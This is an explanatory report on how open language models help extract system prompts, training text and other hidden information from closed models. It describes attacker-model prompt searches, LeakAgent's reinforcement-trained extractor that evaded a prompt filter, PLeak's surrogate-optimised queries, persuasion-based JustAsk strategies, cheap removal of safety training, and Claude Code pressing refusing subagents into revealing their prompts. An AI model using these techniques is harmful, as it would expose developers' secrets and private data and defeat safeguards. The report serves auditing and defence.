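# Using open language models to extract hidden information from closed ones

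## What the question asks, and what an open model adds

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people use one through a website, or by connecting their own software to a company's server, and never have a copy of it. The company, or provider, does not release the numbers that make up the model, the text it learned from, the instructions that precede each conversation, or, often, the working that comes before an answer. Researchers have recovered some of this material with ordinary queries. Many of their methods also use a second model, which anyone can download, to write the queries, to practise on or to interpret the replies. A provider or auditor who wants to know what outsiders can extract from a closed product has to know how much that second model helps, and against which targets.

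### Open and closed models

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that turn its input into its output. A closed model's provider keeps the weights private, so others can only query the model. An open model's weights are available for anyone to download, run and retrain. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, but also requires an open model to come with its tokenizer, a full account of its architecture and enough code to obtain every probability it computes.

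Their account of a closed model helps anyone judging a leak because it describes a whole product. Text goes in, a hidden procedure handles it, and text comes out. The procedure may contain several models, filters, web search and stored facts about the user. An odd reply may therefore come from a filter rather than the weights, and an outsider can't reliably tell which.

"Open" is also a weaker term than "open source". Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, so releasing the weights alone is not enough. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) counts OLMo, from the institute Ai2, as fully open, and Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1 and the Mistral models as open weights with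 the training data withheld. People still disagree about whether information about the data can substitute for the data itself.

Public training data is useful in extraction research because it lets a researcher determine whether a suspicious output came from the training text. Anyone can search OLMo's training text for this purpose, but nobody outside Meta can search Llama 2's. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reserve "open" for models with public training sets and call LLaMA and Falcon "semi-open". In this report, "open" includes all of these models.

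### What a language model computes

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Sampling means drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even before each draw, so the text varies more.

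The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Such products become tiny, so researchers instead add the logarithms of the individual terms, called log-probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. Low perplexity means the model gave the text's tokens high probability on average.

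A system prompt is a set of instructions that a provider or developer places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. The model processes these instructions as tokens that influence every probability that follows, so replies can carry traces of them. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a task by training it further on additional data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "reasoning systems" for systems that generate intermediate steps before a final output. Hidden reasoning consists of those steps when the provider withholds them or shows only a summary.

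### Where the field began

Model stealing came before chatbots. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked services from Amazon and BigML that sold predictions by the query, using models they had trained in their own accounts as victims. The services returned a confidence value with each prediction. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, that value is

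$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta)}}$$

so $\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta$, which is a linear equation in the unknown weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $\beta$. An input with $d$ features leaves $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ random queries will almost always determine them. A model of handwritten digits on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. Hiding the confidence values did not stop the theft. Attacks that saw only the predicted label still matched their targets on more than 99% of inputs for several kinds of model, at the price of up to a hundred times as many queries.

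Work on extracting training text from large language models started with GPT-2, an open model that OpenAI had released for download. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 200,000 samples in each of three ways, ranked them by six measures and picked out 1,800 candidates. OpenAI checked these against the training set and found that 604 were memorised. The researchers needed OpenAI's help to confirm this because the dataset had never been published. Outsiders who test a closed model today usually have no such help.

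### What may leak, and who is harmed

The question covers five kinds of hidden information: system prompts, training text, hidden reasoning, behaviour the provider has not disclosed, and facts about the weights.

A leaked system prompt mainly hurts whoever wrote it, because competitors can copy it and people who want to get around its rules can see the exact wording. Users can be harmed too. *Towards Reverse Engineering of Language Models* (Ti, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which an eavesdropper who sees only a model's output reconstructs the whole input, including what the user typed. Not every system prompt is secret, though, so an auditor should look for a published version before calling a recovered prompt a leak. Michaelov and colleagues name Claude as one of the few closed products whose provider publishes any part of the system prompt.

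Extracting training text can harm people who have never used the model. Among the 604 GPT-2 examples, Carlini and colleagues found 46 with the names of individuals outside the news and 32 with contact details, half of them belonging to private persons. All of it was already on the public web, but they argue that it can still do harm, because a phone number posted for one purpose can turn up in an unrelated conversation. According to Google Research's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, the potential for harm is greatest when the public can use the model but cannot see its training data, which is the case for most closed products. Nasr and colleagues presume that providers keep this data secret to hide how they collect it and any private or licensed text it contains.

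Hidden reasoning is valuable to a rival because training its own model on the steps that led to an answer works better than training it on the answer alone. The reasoning might also repeat passages from a confidential document that the provider's filters would have kept out of the final answer.

Undisclosed behaviour is a difficult case because the secrecy itself may cause harm. Providers rarely document their filters and do not always announce changes. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both closed, differed by up to 60%. A customer who had built on the earlier version had good reason to want to know about the change. But exposing the behaviour also has a downside when it is a safeguard. Tramèr and colleagues noted in 2016 that spam and malware detectors become easier to evade once an adversary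 knows how they classify inputs.

Facts about a closed model's weights affect the provider's competitive position and, to some extent, its security. OpenAI cited both when it declined to publish GPT-4's size or architecture. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) nevertheless recovered the final layer of two small closed OpenAI models for under $20. That layer shows the network's width, which often correlates with its total size, but it is far from enough to make a usable copy of the model.

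### Three levels of access to a closed model

How much of this an outsider can extract depends on what the provider's interface returns. The most restrictive interfaces return only text. An attacker can then estimate the probability of each reply by repeating a query and counting how often each reply appears, but this is imprecise and expensive.

At the next level, the interface returns text with log-probabilities, typically for the few most likely tokens at each position. Only some providers offer this. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired or superseded, that has supplied the full distribution or the probability of a token the user chooses. Some famous results therefore depend on access that is no longer known to be available. The GPT-2 paper, for example, assumed an attacker who could compute the probability of any text, and described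 this as highly realistic, citing GPT-3's interface. Anyone repeating the method on a current closed model has to find a substitute for those probabilities.

The third level is fine-tuning through the provider's interface. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer queries the result. The provider keeps the weights, but the customer has changed how the model behaves, sometimes in ways the provider had trained it to avoid. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhan and colleagues that removed a closed model's safety training this way. Ti and colleagues report that fine-tuning a production model to complete given openings made it output considerably more training text.

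OpenAI is closing this route. It lists the creation of new self-serve fine-tuning jobs as restricted, with an end date of January 6, 2027. According to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can keep training until then, and models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. An auditor of OpenAI's models should therefore check which older fine-tuning results anyone can still reproduce.

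The usual labels for these levels of access are unreliable. Ti and colleagues call text-only access "black-box" and access to probabilities "grey-box", while the GPT-2 paper used "black-box" for an attacker who had every probability. Checking what the interface returned is safer than relying on the label.

### What an open model gives an attacker

An open model gives attackers the weights they need to compute gradients. A gradient measures how much the probability of a given output would rise or fall with a small change to the model or its input. Attackers can use this to direct their search for an effective prompt instead of trying prompts blindly. *Alpaca against Vicuna* (Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2024) classes Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known method of this kind, as a white-box attack, meaning one that requires access to the model's internals.

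The holder of an open model also sees the full probability distribution at every step, for any text, along with the model's internal states. The version stays fixed, so a result from March can be compared with one from June. The holder can retrain the model without anyone's permission, often cheaply, including to stop it from refusing to write probing prompts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of the open Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

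An open model can also be queried in much larger volumes, because no provider is watching the queries or able to suspend an account. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models, and extended this to 500 billion for GPT-Neo 6B. With ChatGPT, a closed model, they paid about $200 in query fees to recover just over ten thousand training examples. Running an open model still takes hardware and some skill, but each further query costs little more than electricity.

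All of these advantages concern the open model. An attacker can use them to learn about the closed model only when something links the two: a prompt that works on both, a pattern that both share in their replies, or a set of answers collected from the closed model. Many claims about extraction are weak on this point. Testing an attack on Llama with full access shows what it can achieve when the attacker has the weights, but its effectiveness against a closed model must be measured separately.

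### Five parts an open model can play

An attacker model writes or refines the prompts sent to the target model, which is the model someone is trying to extract information from. Kassem and colleagues used Zephyr 7B, an open model, as the attacker. It produced 24 rewordings of a prompt in each of three rounds, and the experimenters kept whichever brought the target's reply closest to a known training text. In the main experiments, a closed model, GPT-4, wrote the opening prompt, and the main targets, including Alpaca, Vicuna and OLMo, were all open.

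An attacker can develop an attack on a surrogate model in place of the target. Ti and colleagues describe PLeak, which uses gradients to optimise a query that makes a model reveal its system prompt piece by piece. Closed models don't expose gradients, so an attacker must first optimise the query on an open surrogate and hope it also works on the closed model.

An inverter is a model that predicts a language model's input from its output. Its developers train it on many pairs of inputs and outputs. Given a reply generated from a hidden prompt, it generates a guess at that prompt. Depending on its design, it uses either next-token probabilities or ordinary text.

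A model may give a passage high probability because it memorised the passage, or because the passage is easy to predict, like a list of the numbers from 1 to 100. A reference model helps distinguish the two by showing how predictable the text is without special knowledge of it. In the GPT-2 study, the smallest GPT-2 served as a reference for the largest. When the researchers ranked plain samples by the large model's perplexity alone, 9 of the 100 they inspected were memorised text. When they ranked by the contrast between the two models, 41 were. Using zlib, an ordinary file compressor, as the reference instead of the small model raised the count to 59, though the small model turned up more of the rare material, such as long random identifiers.

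In distillation, a student model is trained on another model's outputs. In the simplest case, someone puts a large set of questions to a closed model, discards the poor answers and fine-tunes an open model on the rest. The student learns to imitate the closed model in the areas the questions covered, and its weights, unlike the closed model's, can be inspected. Training a strong general-purpose student this way takes a great many queries, so distillation campaigns may spread them over many accounts.

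## Using an open model to write the probing prompts

A closed model's reply to a request for its system prompt or a page of its training text depends heavily on how the request is worded. A person soon runs out of new wordings to try, but an open model running on the attacker's own computer can write thousands overnight.

### The search loop

Most automated methods repeat four steps:

1. The attacker model takes a starting prompt and writes a batch of variants.
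2. A script sends each variant to the target model and saves the reply.
3. A scoring function gives each reply a number, which should rise with the amount of hidden text in it.
4. The best variants become the starting point for the next batch.

The loop works even against an interface that returns only text. Its weak point is step 3, where the attacker measures how much hidden text a reply contains by comparing the reply with the hidden text, which a real attacker doesn't have. Researchers get around this by using text they already hold, planting a secret themselves, or training another model to predict which prompts will work. Their choice affects how much anyone can conclude about a real attack.

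### Searching for training text with a 7B attacker

Instruction-tuned models, which answer requests rather than just continue text, often fail to continue a passage from their training data. Kassem and colleagues tested whether these models had lost the passage or only needed a different prompt. They used the first third of each 200-, 300- or 500-token passage as the opening and the rest as the text to recover. The standard test gives the target model the opening and compares its reply with the true continuation. Their method instead gives the target an instruction that GPT-4 writes from the passage and Zephyr 7B then rewords.

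Each prompt $p$ receives the score

$$\mathcal{O}(p)=\alpha\,\mathrm{LCS}\big(M(p),d_{\text{suffix}}\big)-(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{LCS}\big(p,d_{\text{suffix}}\big)$$

where $M(p)$ is the target's reply and $d_{\text{suffix}}$ is the true continuation. LCS stands for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The researchers compute it as ROUGE-L, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. The first term rewards replies that resemble the training text. The second penalises prompts that resemble it, because otherwise the search could paste the passage into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it.

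Take $\alpha=0.4$, their setting for 200-token passages of code, and apply it to one of their published examples, a request for a Java class. The first version of the request overlapped with the true text by 0.075 and drew a reply that overlapped by 0.096:

$$0.4\times0.096-0.6\times0.075\approx-0.007$$

After the search, a reworded request with the same 0.075 overlap drew a reply at 0.490:

$$0.4\times0.490-0.6\times0.075=0.151$$

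If a prompt contains most of the passage, with an overlap of 0.80, and the target repeats the passage with an overlap of 0.90, the prompt scores $0.36-0.48=-0.12$. This is lower than the score of the search's starting prompt.

Three rounds of 24 variants take 72 queries per passage, and scoring the starting prompt takes one more. The researchers used 15,000 passages for the models built on Llama, so a full run takes more than a million queries per target. With an open target, the search takes about 1.3 minutes per passage on two V100 graphics cards. The provider of a closed model might well notice a million requests in clusters of near-duplicates.

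The search found 23.7% more overlap with the training text than the standard test did. That figure is a relative gain. In absolute terms the average gain was about 5 points on a scale of 100, and the best was about 12, for the open model Tulu on 500-token passages from GitHub, where the score rose from 0.247 to 0.363. (The main text of the paper pairs 24.7% with 35.9%, but 35.9% is Tulu's average over all three lengths.)

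The gain also varied a lot between targets. Over the fifteen combinations of source and length in the appendix, the relative gain averaged about 40% for Alpaca, 34% for Tulu and 10% for Vicuna. The biggest gain was 81%, where the standard test had done worst. Alpaca's score on 500-token book passages rose from a very low 0.104 to 0.189. In a few cases the search did worse than the standard test, for example by 11.6% for Vicuna on short arXiv passages.

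Scores this low are hard to interpret because two texts on the same subject share many words in the same order anyway. Kassem and colleagues checked this with a collection of books, some from the training data and some from outside it. Their method scored 0.233 on the first group and 0.167 on the second. So most of a score around 0.2 may come from predictable wording, and the gap of 0.066 is better evidence that the model memorised something. The results for the Llama family are also less certain because the researchers had to draw their passages from RedPajama, a public reconstruction of the training data, and can't be sure that every passage was in the original.

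They conclude that, with the right prompt, instruction-tuned models can reveal at least as much training text as their base models. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) suggests that most of the difficulty lies in finding that prompt. It compared ordinary prompts with the standard attack on three fully open models, including OLMo 3 32B, and checked every output against the whole training corpus. Prompts written in natural sentences extracted much less than the standard attack. Nobody had optimised those prompts, so the result is compatible with the earlier one, but it means that a conversational style is not enough by itself.

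The main targets were all open models, which limits what the results show about the threat to closed products. The only closed model tested was GPT-4o, in a small test with 200 book passages and 100 *New York Times* articles. The optimised prompts reached an average overlap of about 25%, twice what a plain request achieved. This is weak evidence of memorised text, because books outside the training data had an overlap of 16.7% in the earlier check.

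The other is that the default setting assumes an attacker who already has the passage. The search did about as well when it worked from only the opening. To score replies without the rest of the passage, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a prompt would draw out memorised text, using 20,000 prompts from earlier searches that had used the full text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, averaged 70%. This measures how well the classifier sorts prompts, not how much unknown text a search guided by it would recover.

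*Retracing the Past* (2025) avoids the problem differently. It optimises prompts until the model is very uncertain about its next token, because models are more likely to recite training data in that state. Computing that uncertainty directly requires the next-token probabilities, so the method suits open models better than most closed ones.

Kassem and colleagues call their method mainly an auditing tool. The second limit hardly matters for a provider, which has its own training text and can run the search on its own model with exact scores and no fees.

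In their comparison of attackers, the open Zephyr beat GPT-4 as the rewording model by about 0.05 on 200-token passages, and GPT-4 matched it only at 500. Using the target as its own attacker worked less well. When the open model Mixtral replaced GPT-4 in writing the opening prompt for Alpaca, reconstruction fell by only 4%. An attacker can therefore run this whole search without a closed model, so no provider can stop it by refusing to write the prompts.

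### Training the attacker with rewards

Zephyr's weights don't change during that search, so what it finds for one passage doesn't help with the next. *LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead trained the attacker, an open model called Llama 3 8B Instruct, using reinforcement learning. This method adjusts a model's weights to make outputs that earn a high numerical reward more likely. In each round, the attacker writes a prompt of 15 to 64 tokens, the target replies, and the reward depends on how closely the reply matches the hidden text. Training needs access to the attacker's weights but not to the target's. Investigator models, which a later section covers, are trained in a similar way to search for undisclosed behaviour.

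The obvious reward is 1 if the reply contains the hidden text exactly and 0 otherwise. Early in training this teaches the attacker nothing. Almost every prompt fails, so a prompt that drew out half the secret and a prompt that drew out a polite refusal both receive 0, and the attacker has no reason to prefer the better one. It is then searching at random through an enormous number of possible prompts. Nie and colleagues therefore give partial credit:

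$$R(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{d})=(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{SWES}_{\text{norm}}(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{d})+\lambda\,\frac{1}{\big||\mathbf{u}|-|\mathbf{d}|\big|},\qquad\lambda=0.1$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the reply, $\mathbf{d}$ is the hidden text, and bars denote length. SWES, the sliding-window word edit similarity, starts from the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. When the reply is longer than the hidden text, a window the length of the hidden text moves along the reply and the best match counts, so the attacker still gets a high reward if the model surrounds its system prompt with other text. A smooth curve then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The second term favours replies of about the right length. As printed, this term divides by zero when the lengths are equal, so the released code is a better reference for checking the scores.

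The researchers first tried simpler measures of meaning, but these scored some replies too highly. For example, if the system prompt tells the model to act as a translator, a reply that merely behaves like a translator is close in meaning to the prompt but reveals none of its wording. Counting word edits distinguishes such a reply from one that reveals the prompt's wording.

Two more features keep the attacker from relying on a single strategy. It samples the first few tokens of each prompt at a high temperature to vary the openings, and it receives a bonus of 0.2 for prompts unlike the successful ones it has already found. Removing the bonus lowered the average similarity by 10% in a test on Llama 3.1 8B. Training remains unstable, and some runs fail because of an unlucky random seed.

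### What the trained attacker recovered

For system prompts, the researchers could train directly against closed targets, because customers who use a model through its programming interface write the system prompt themselves. The researchers could therefore install a known prompt, attack it and compute the reward. They took 88 prompts for training and 58 for testing from a public collection. The table below gives scores for the three closed targets. The first number in each cell is the researchers' own edit-based similarity, and the second is ROUGE. PromptFuzz is a fuzzing method that mutates existing prompts more or less at random and keeps the ones that work. The third row is a GPT-4o agent that refines prompts by reasoning about earlier failures.

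| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 0.471 / 0.522 | 0.311 / 0.376 | 0.489 / 0.432 |
| PromptFuzz | 0.655 / 0.612 | 0.392 / 0.456 | 0.527 / 0.510 |
| GPT-4o agent | 0.599 / 0.562 | 0.498 / 0.540 | 0.512 / 0.532 |
| LeakAgent | 0.745 / 0.767 | 0.640 / 0.655 | 0.530 / 0.551 |

Training helped a great deal on the two OpenAI models but very little on Claude 3 Haiku, where LeakAgent and PromptFuzz were nearly tied on the first measure. On the open Llama 3.1 70B, PromptFuzz did slightly better than LeakAgent.

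These scores also overstate how well every method in the table works. Each prompt went to the target ten times, and only the reply closest to the true system prompt counted. An attacker who doesn't know the true prompt can't tell which reply is closest. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) also object in *Just Ask* that LeakAgent was trained on a small set of system prompts with no defences in them.

Nie and colleagues then took the prompts they had developed on GPT-4o and tried them on 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs. They report that these prompts succeeded on all 12, while hand-written prompts succeeded on 9. The researchers did not have the true system prompts, so people who knew the field judged whether each extracted text was related to the application. A plausible invention could pass that test. Hand-written prompts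 already do well on such applications. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) reports that basic ones succeeded on 80.2% of the top GPTs.

LeakAgent's advantage was clearer when the researchers put PromptGuard, Meta's filter for malicious prompts, in front of the applications. Hand-written prompts, fuzzing and the GPT-4o agent all fell to zero, while LeakAgent still scored 12 out of 12, probably because its prompts were unlike those the filter had learned to recognise.

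A provider can use the same prompts for defence. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse the prompts LeakAgent had found. A new attacker trained against the modified model reached an average similarity of 0.063, compared with 0.718 before the fine-tuning. The modified model scored the same on sentiment classification, lost some accuracy in answering questions about a text and gained a little in mathematics. They tested the defence only on this small open model.

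Training text was much harder to extract. The researchers trained the attacker against OLMo, a fully open model, in two stages. They first rewarded it for extracting text that matched any part of the training data, then picked a promising passage and rewarded it for recovering as much of that passage as possible. Of 20,000 queries, 5.9% produced a match, compared with 0.04% for an older hand-written attack that asks the model to repeat something forever.

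The 5.9% counts matching replies, not distinct passages, and the second stage pushes the attacker towards a passage it has already found. The sample prompts in the appendix are all about Amazon's cloud service. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tried recovered only a tiny share of the training tokens, and that their attacker often wrote random strings of tokens instead of readable prompts.

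### Moving a prompt from an open model to a closed one

Training against a closed target shows the provider every failed attempt. Developing the prompt on an open surrogate avoids this, but only helps if the prompt still works on the closed model.

Nie and colleagues tested how well prompts that extract system prompts from one model work on others. They took the five best prompts that each automated method had found on each of six models and tried them on the other five without retraining. When prompts developed on the open Llama 3.1 8B were used on GPT-4o, the similarity between the extracted text and the real system prompt fell by 37.7% on average across the methods and by 26.4% for LeakAgent. On Claude 3 Haiku, it fell by 28.7% on average and by 5.6% for LeakAgent. Prompts developed on closed models lost only 14.1% on average when used on open ones, and a few did better there than on the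 original model. The researchers think this is because a prompt that gets past strong safety training usually gets past weaker training too, while the reverse happens less often. An auditor with access to several models should probably develop prompts on the best-defended one.

PLeak, which uses a surrogate's gradients to optimise its queries, transferred badly in the same study. Queries optimised on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 2 of the 12 GPT Store applications. Zheng and colleagues tested PLeak on newer models, using a system prompt of 1,168 tokens whose text they knew. Its best similarity was 0.766 on the open DeepSeek V3, 0.722 on the closed Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.454 on GPT-4o. Raccoon, a fixed catalogue of hand-written templates, beat it on all four models they tried, with 0.950 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.701 on GPT-4o, so access to a surrogate's gradients gave PLeak no advantage over hand-written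 prompts on those models. These scores are not comparable with LeakAgent's, because they measure closeness in meaning, the kind of measure that Nie and colleagues had found too generous.

Shared training data may partly explain why a prompt that works on an open model also works on a closed one. Developers train on much of the same public web text, so different models can memorise the same popular passages and learn similar ways of replying.

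Similar tuning probably helps too. Alpaca's developers tuned it on 52,000 examples generated by GPT-3.5, and Vicuna's used 70,000 of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so both models learned to answer partly by imitating a closed one. Zheng and colleagues found that 11 of 41 commercially available models named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI, which they attribute to training data containing other models' output.

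A third idea is that networks trained on similar text represent requests in similar ways, so wording that influences one also influences the other. Neither Kassem and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues tested this. Kassem and colleagues did find that their optimised prompts produced similar patterns of scores on Alpaca, Tulu and Vicuna, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 would mean identical patterns. But all three models began as Llama, so this is close to the easiest case for transfer.

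Prompts written with an open model can fail on a closed one for several reasons. A search guided by gradients can exploit quirks of one model's weights or tokenizer that no other model shares. The closed model may have been trained to refuse in different cases, and a filter may screen the prompts it receives. Prompts that get around safety training also have mixed results when moved from open models to closed ones.

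No prompt can recover training text that the target never learned. A system prompt is easier to extract because it is part of the target's input during the attack, so a general trick for making models repeat their input may be enough. Kassem and colleagues included one method that depends on transfer, in which a small open model from the Pythia family is trained to read text backwards and guess which prompt would lead to a given passage. On Alpaca, Tulu and Vicuna, its prompts did worse on average than supplying the passage's opening, for every source of text.

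### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

The closed models that LeakAgent targeted all date from 2024. Zheng and colleagues compared methods on later models and included PLeak but not LeakAgent. The next section covers JustAsk, the conversational method they propose.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 363 open and closed models. Each model had a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and orders never to reveal it. A human researcher steered the attacker, a software agent running on the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An attempt succeeded only if the exact code appeared in a reply. This all-or-nothing score fails as a training reward, but the attacker was not being trained, and it could read the replies and change its approach.

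The agent obtained the code from 296 models and failed to obtain it from 50, including the closed models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. It succeeded with closed models that were only slightly older, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Another 17 models could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio.

Ready-made techniques produced 234 of the 296 successes, so much of the result owed little to the attacker model's inventiveness. Two more came from techniques the agent had found in the literature, and 59 came during about five and a half hours when it worked alone. The researcher then steered it through the hardest remaining models, which produced one more success in roughly 2,700 conversations.

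Serpa and colleagues counted a model as captured after a single success and did not repeat attempts to see how often each model would leak. They stress that a model that held out is not necessarily secure. The 50 that held out include GPT-5, although the later GPT-5.4 leaked, and Hermes 3 405B, an open model built on Llama 3.1. The code was also meaningless, and a model might guard a password or a customer's records either more carefully or less.

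## Recovering a system prompt through conversation

Serpa and colleagues planted a 16-character code, which a reply either contains or doesn't. Success is much harder to define for a real system prompt, which may run to several thousand tokens. A competitor who wants to copy the product needs the prompt's rules, its tools and the order in which the application does things, and some of that can leak without the exact wording.

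### Why a model can repeat its system prompt

An application doesn't keep its system prompt in a separate compartment. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, write the arrangement as

$$r=f_\theta(p\oplus q)$$

where $p$ is the system prompt, $q$ is the user's query, $\oplus$ joins the two texts end to end, $f_\theta$ is the model and $r$ is its reply. Language models are very good at copying text from earlier in their input, and users rely on this whenever they ask for a quotation from a document. So the model has everything it needs to recite the prompt. Training it to decline makes recitation less likely, as does an instruction in the prompt itself, but neither puts the text out of reach.

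Zheng and colleagues draw on earlier research into jailbreaks to explain why the training fails. It covers a limited range of requests, so a model may not recognise one in an unusual form. It also conflicts with the training to be helpful, so a model may comply when a request comes with a plausible reason.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked for an explanation of leaks in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They found that in the first steps of a leaking reply, attention moves away from the instruction not to disclose and towards the attacker's query, which they call attention drift. The query's tokens get higher matching scores, and a function called softmax exaggerates the difference when it turns the scores into shares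 that add up to 1. In an invented example, if the instruction scores 2 and the query scores 3, their shares are 27% and 73%. If the query's score rises to 5, the instruction's share falls to about 5%. Measuring attention requires access to a model's internals, so the finding extends to closed products only by analogy.

Leaks are common in deployed products. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They took their queries from public security collections and sent each one ten times. Between 81% and 93.5% of the applications on each platform leaked, and about 52% of those that leaked had instructions not to. Where possible, the researchers asked the developer to confirm the leak. Otherwise, they required consistent content in at least seven of the ten replies and agreement between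 two reviewers. Made-up text could also meet this standard if the application repeated it consistently.

All the leaked prompts revealed how their applications worked. About 5% exposed workflow details, and 1.6% exposed access secrets. One popular travel planner had the key to a paid mapping service written into its system prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

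### PLeak: optimising a query on an open model

Developers on Poe had hidden the system prompts of 3,945 of 7,165 applications. When Hui and colleagues began their work, most attackers hand-wrote the queries they used to extract such prompts. Their method, PLeak, instead used a query that a computer had optimised on a surrogate model.

The attacker first collects a set $D$ of sample system prompts. The aim is to find a single query that makes the surrogate repeat whichever of them precedes it. In simplified notation, the search minimises

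$$\mathcal{L}(q)=-\sum_{p\in D}\frac{1}{n_p}\log\Pr(p\mid p\oplus q)$$

where $n_p$ is the number of tokens in prompt $p$. A lower value means that the surrogate gives a higher average log-probability to the tokens of the prompt it should repeat. Guided by the surrogate's gradients, the program tries the most promising token substitutions and continues until it finds no further improvement.

PLeak first optimises a query to extract only the first few tokens of each sample prompt, then lengthens the goal in stages, because a search that aims for the whole prompt from the start usually gets stuck. The first tokens matter most because a model that has started to recite a text tends to continue. The attacker then sends several optimised queries to the real target and keeps what the replies have in common. If a filter blocks replies that contain the system prompt, a variant of the attack makes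 the model output the prompt in an altered form that the attacker can convert back.

PLeak exactly reconstructed the system prompts of 68% of 50 applications on Poe, using only their text replies. Hand-written queries from earlier research recovered 20%, and jailbreak methods adapted to the task recovered 18%. In separate offline tests, Hui and colleagues found that PLeak's queries still worked well when the surrogate and target had different architectures.

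PLeak's results were the strongest early evidence that an open model could help someone extract a closed product's instructions. On newer targets, however, PLeak has done worse than a catalogue of hand-written templates. It also uses a fixed query, so it can't read a refusal and try something else.

### JustAsk: choosing what to try next

In JustAsk, which Zheng and colleagues released in January 2026 and revised in June, an agent conducts the conversation. An agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps. JustAsk's agent has 28 strategies, 14 for a single message and 14 for several turns. Some change the form of the request or approach the subject gradually. Others use persuasion techniques that work on people, such as appealing to authority or making a small request to prepare for a larger one.

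To decide which strategy to try, the agent uses a rule from the study of slot machines with unknown payouts. It picks the strategy $s$ with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{UCB}(s)=\bar r_s+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

where $\bar r_s$ is the strategy's success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $N$ is the number of attempts with all strategies together. The second term is a bonus for strategies the agent knows little about. Zheng and colleagues set $c$ to $\sqrt2$.

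Suppose the agent has made 10 attempts. A strategy that succeeded in 4 of 6 tries scores

$$\frac{4}{6}+\sqrt2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{6}}\approx0.667+0.876\approx1.54$$

A strategy that it tried once, without success, scores

$$0+\sqrt2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{1}}\approx2.15$$

The agent therefore tries the less-used strategy again, because a single failure is weak evidence. If that strategy fails again, its score drops to 1.55, just below the strategy with four successes, which is now at 1.56.

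It's unclear how much this rule affected the agent's choices in practice. The agent had up to 20 attempts per target, fewer than the number of strategies, and the published algorithm sets every count to zero at the start and stops at the first success. The formula has no value for an untried strategy, and the usual convention is to try every strategy once before repeating any. An agent that followed this convention from a blank record would run out of attempts before it faced a choice like the one above. The rule can matter if the agent keeps its record from earlier targets or uses a smaller set of strategies.

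A test on Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model given a system prompt the researchers knew, gives some idea of how much the method helps. After ten attempts, the full method's best reply had a similarity of 0.889 to the true prompt, compared with 0.867 for choosing strategies at random and 0.801 for a plain request with no strategy. After three attempts, the plain request scored higher than the full method, which reached 0.756.

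### Which model carried out the attack

In their case study, Zheng and colleagues used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as both the attacker and the target. It ran on the closed model Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Code disclosed its own system prompt when asked, but its subagents, which handle parts of a task for it, at first refused. They disclosed theirs after the researchers told Claude Code to use an extraction strategy on them. The five extracted prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

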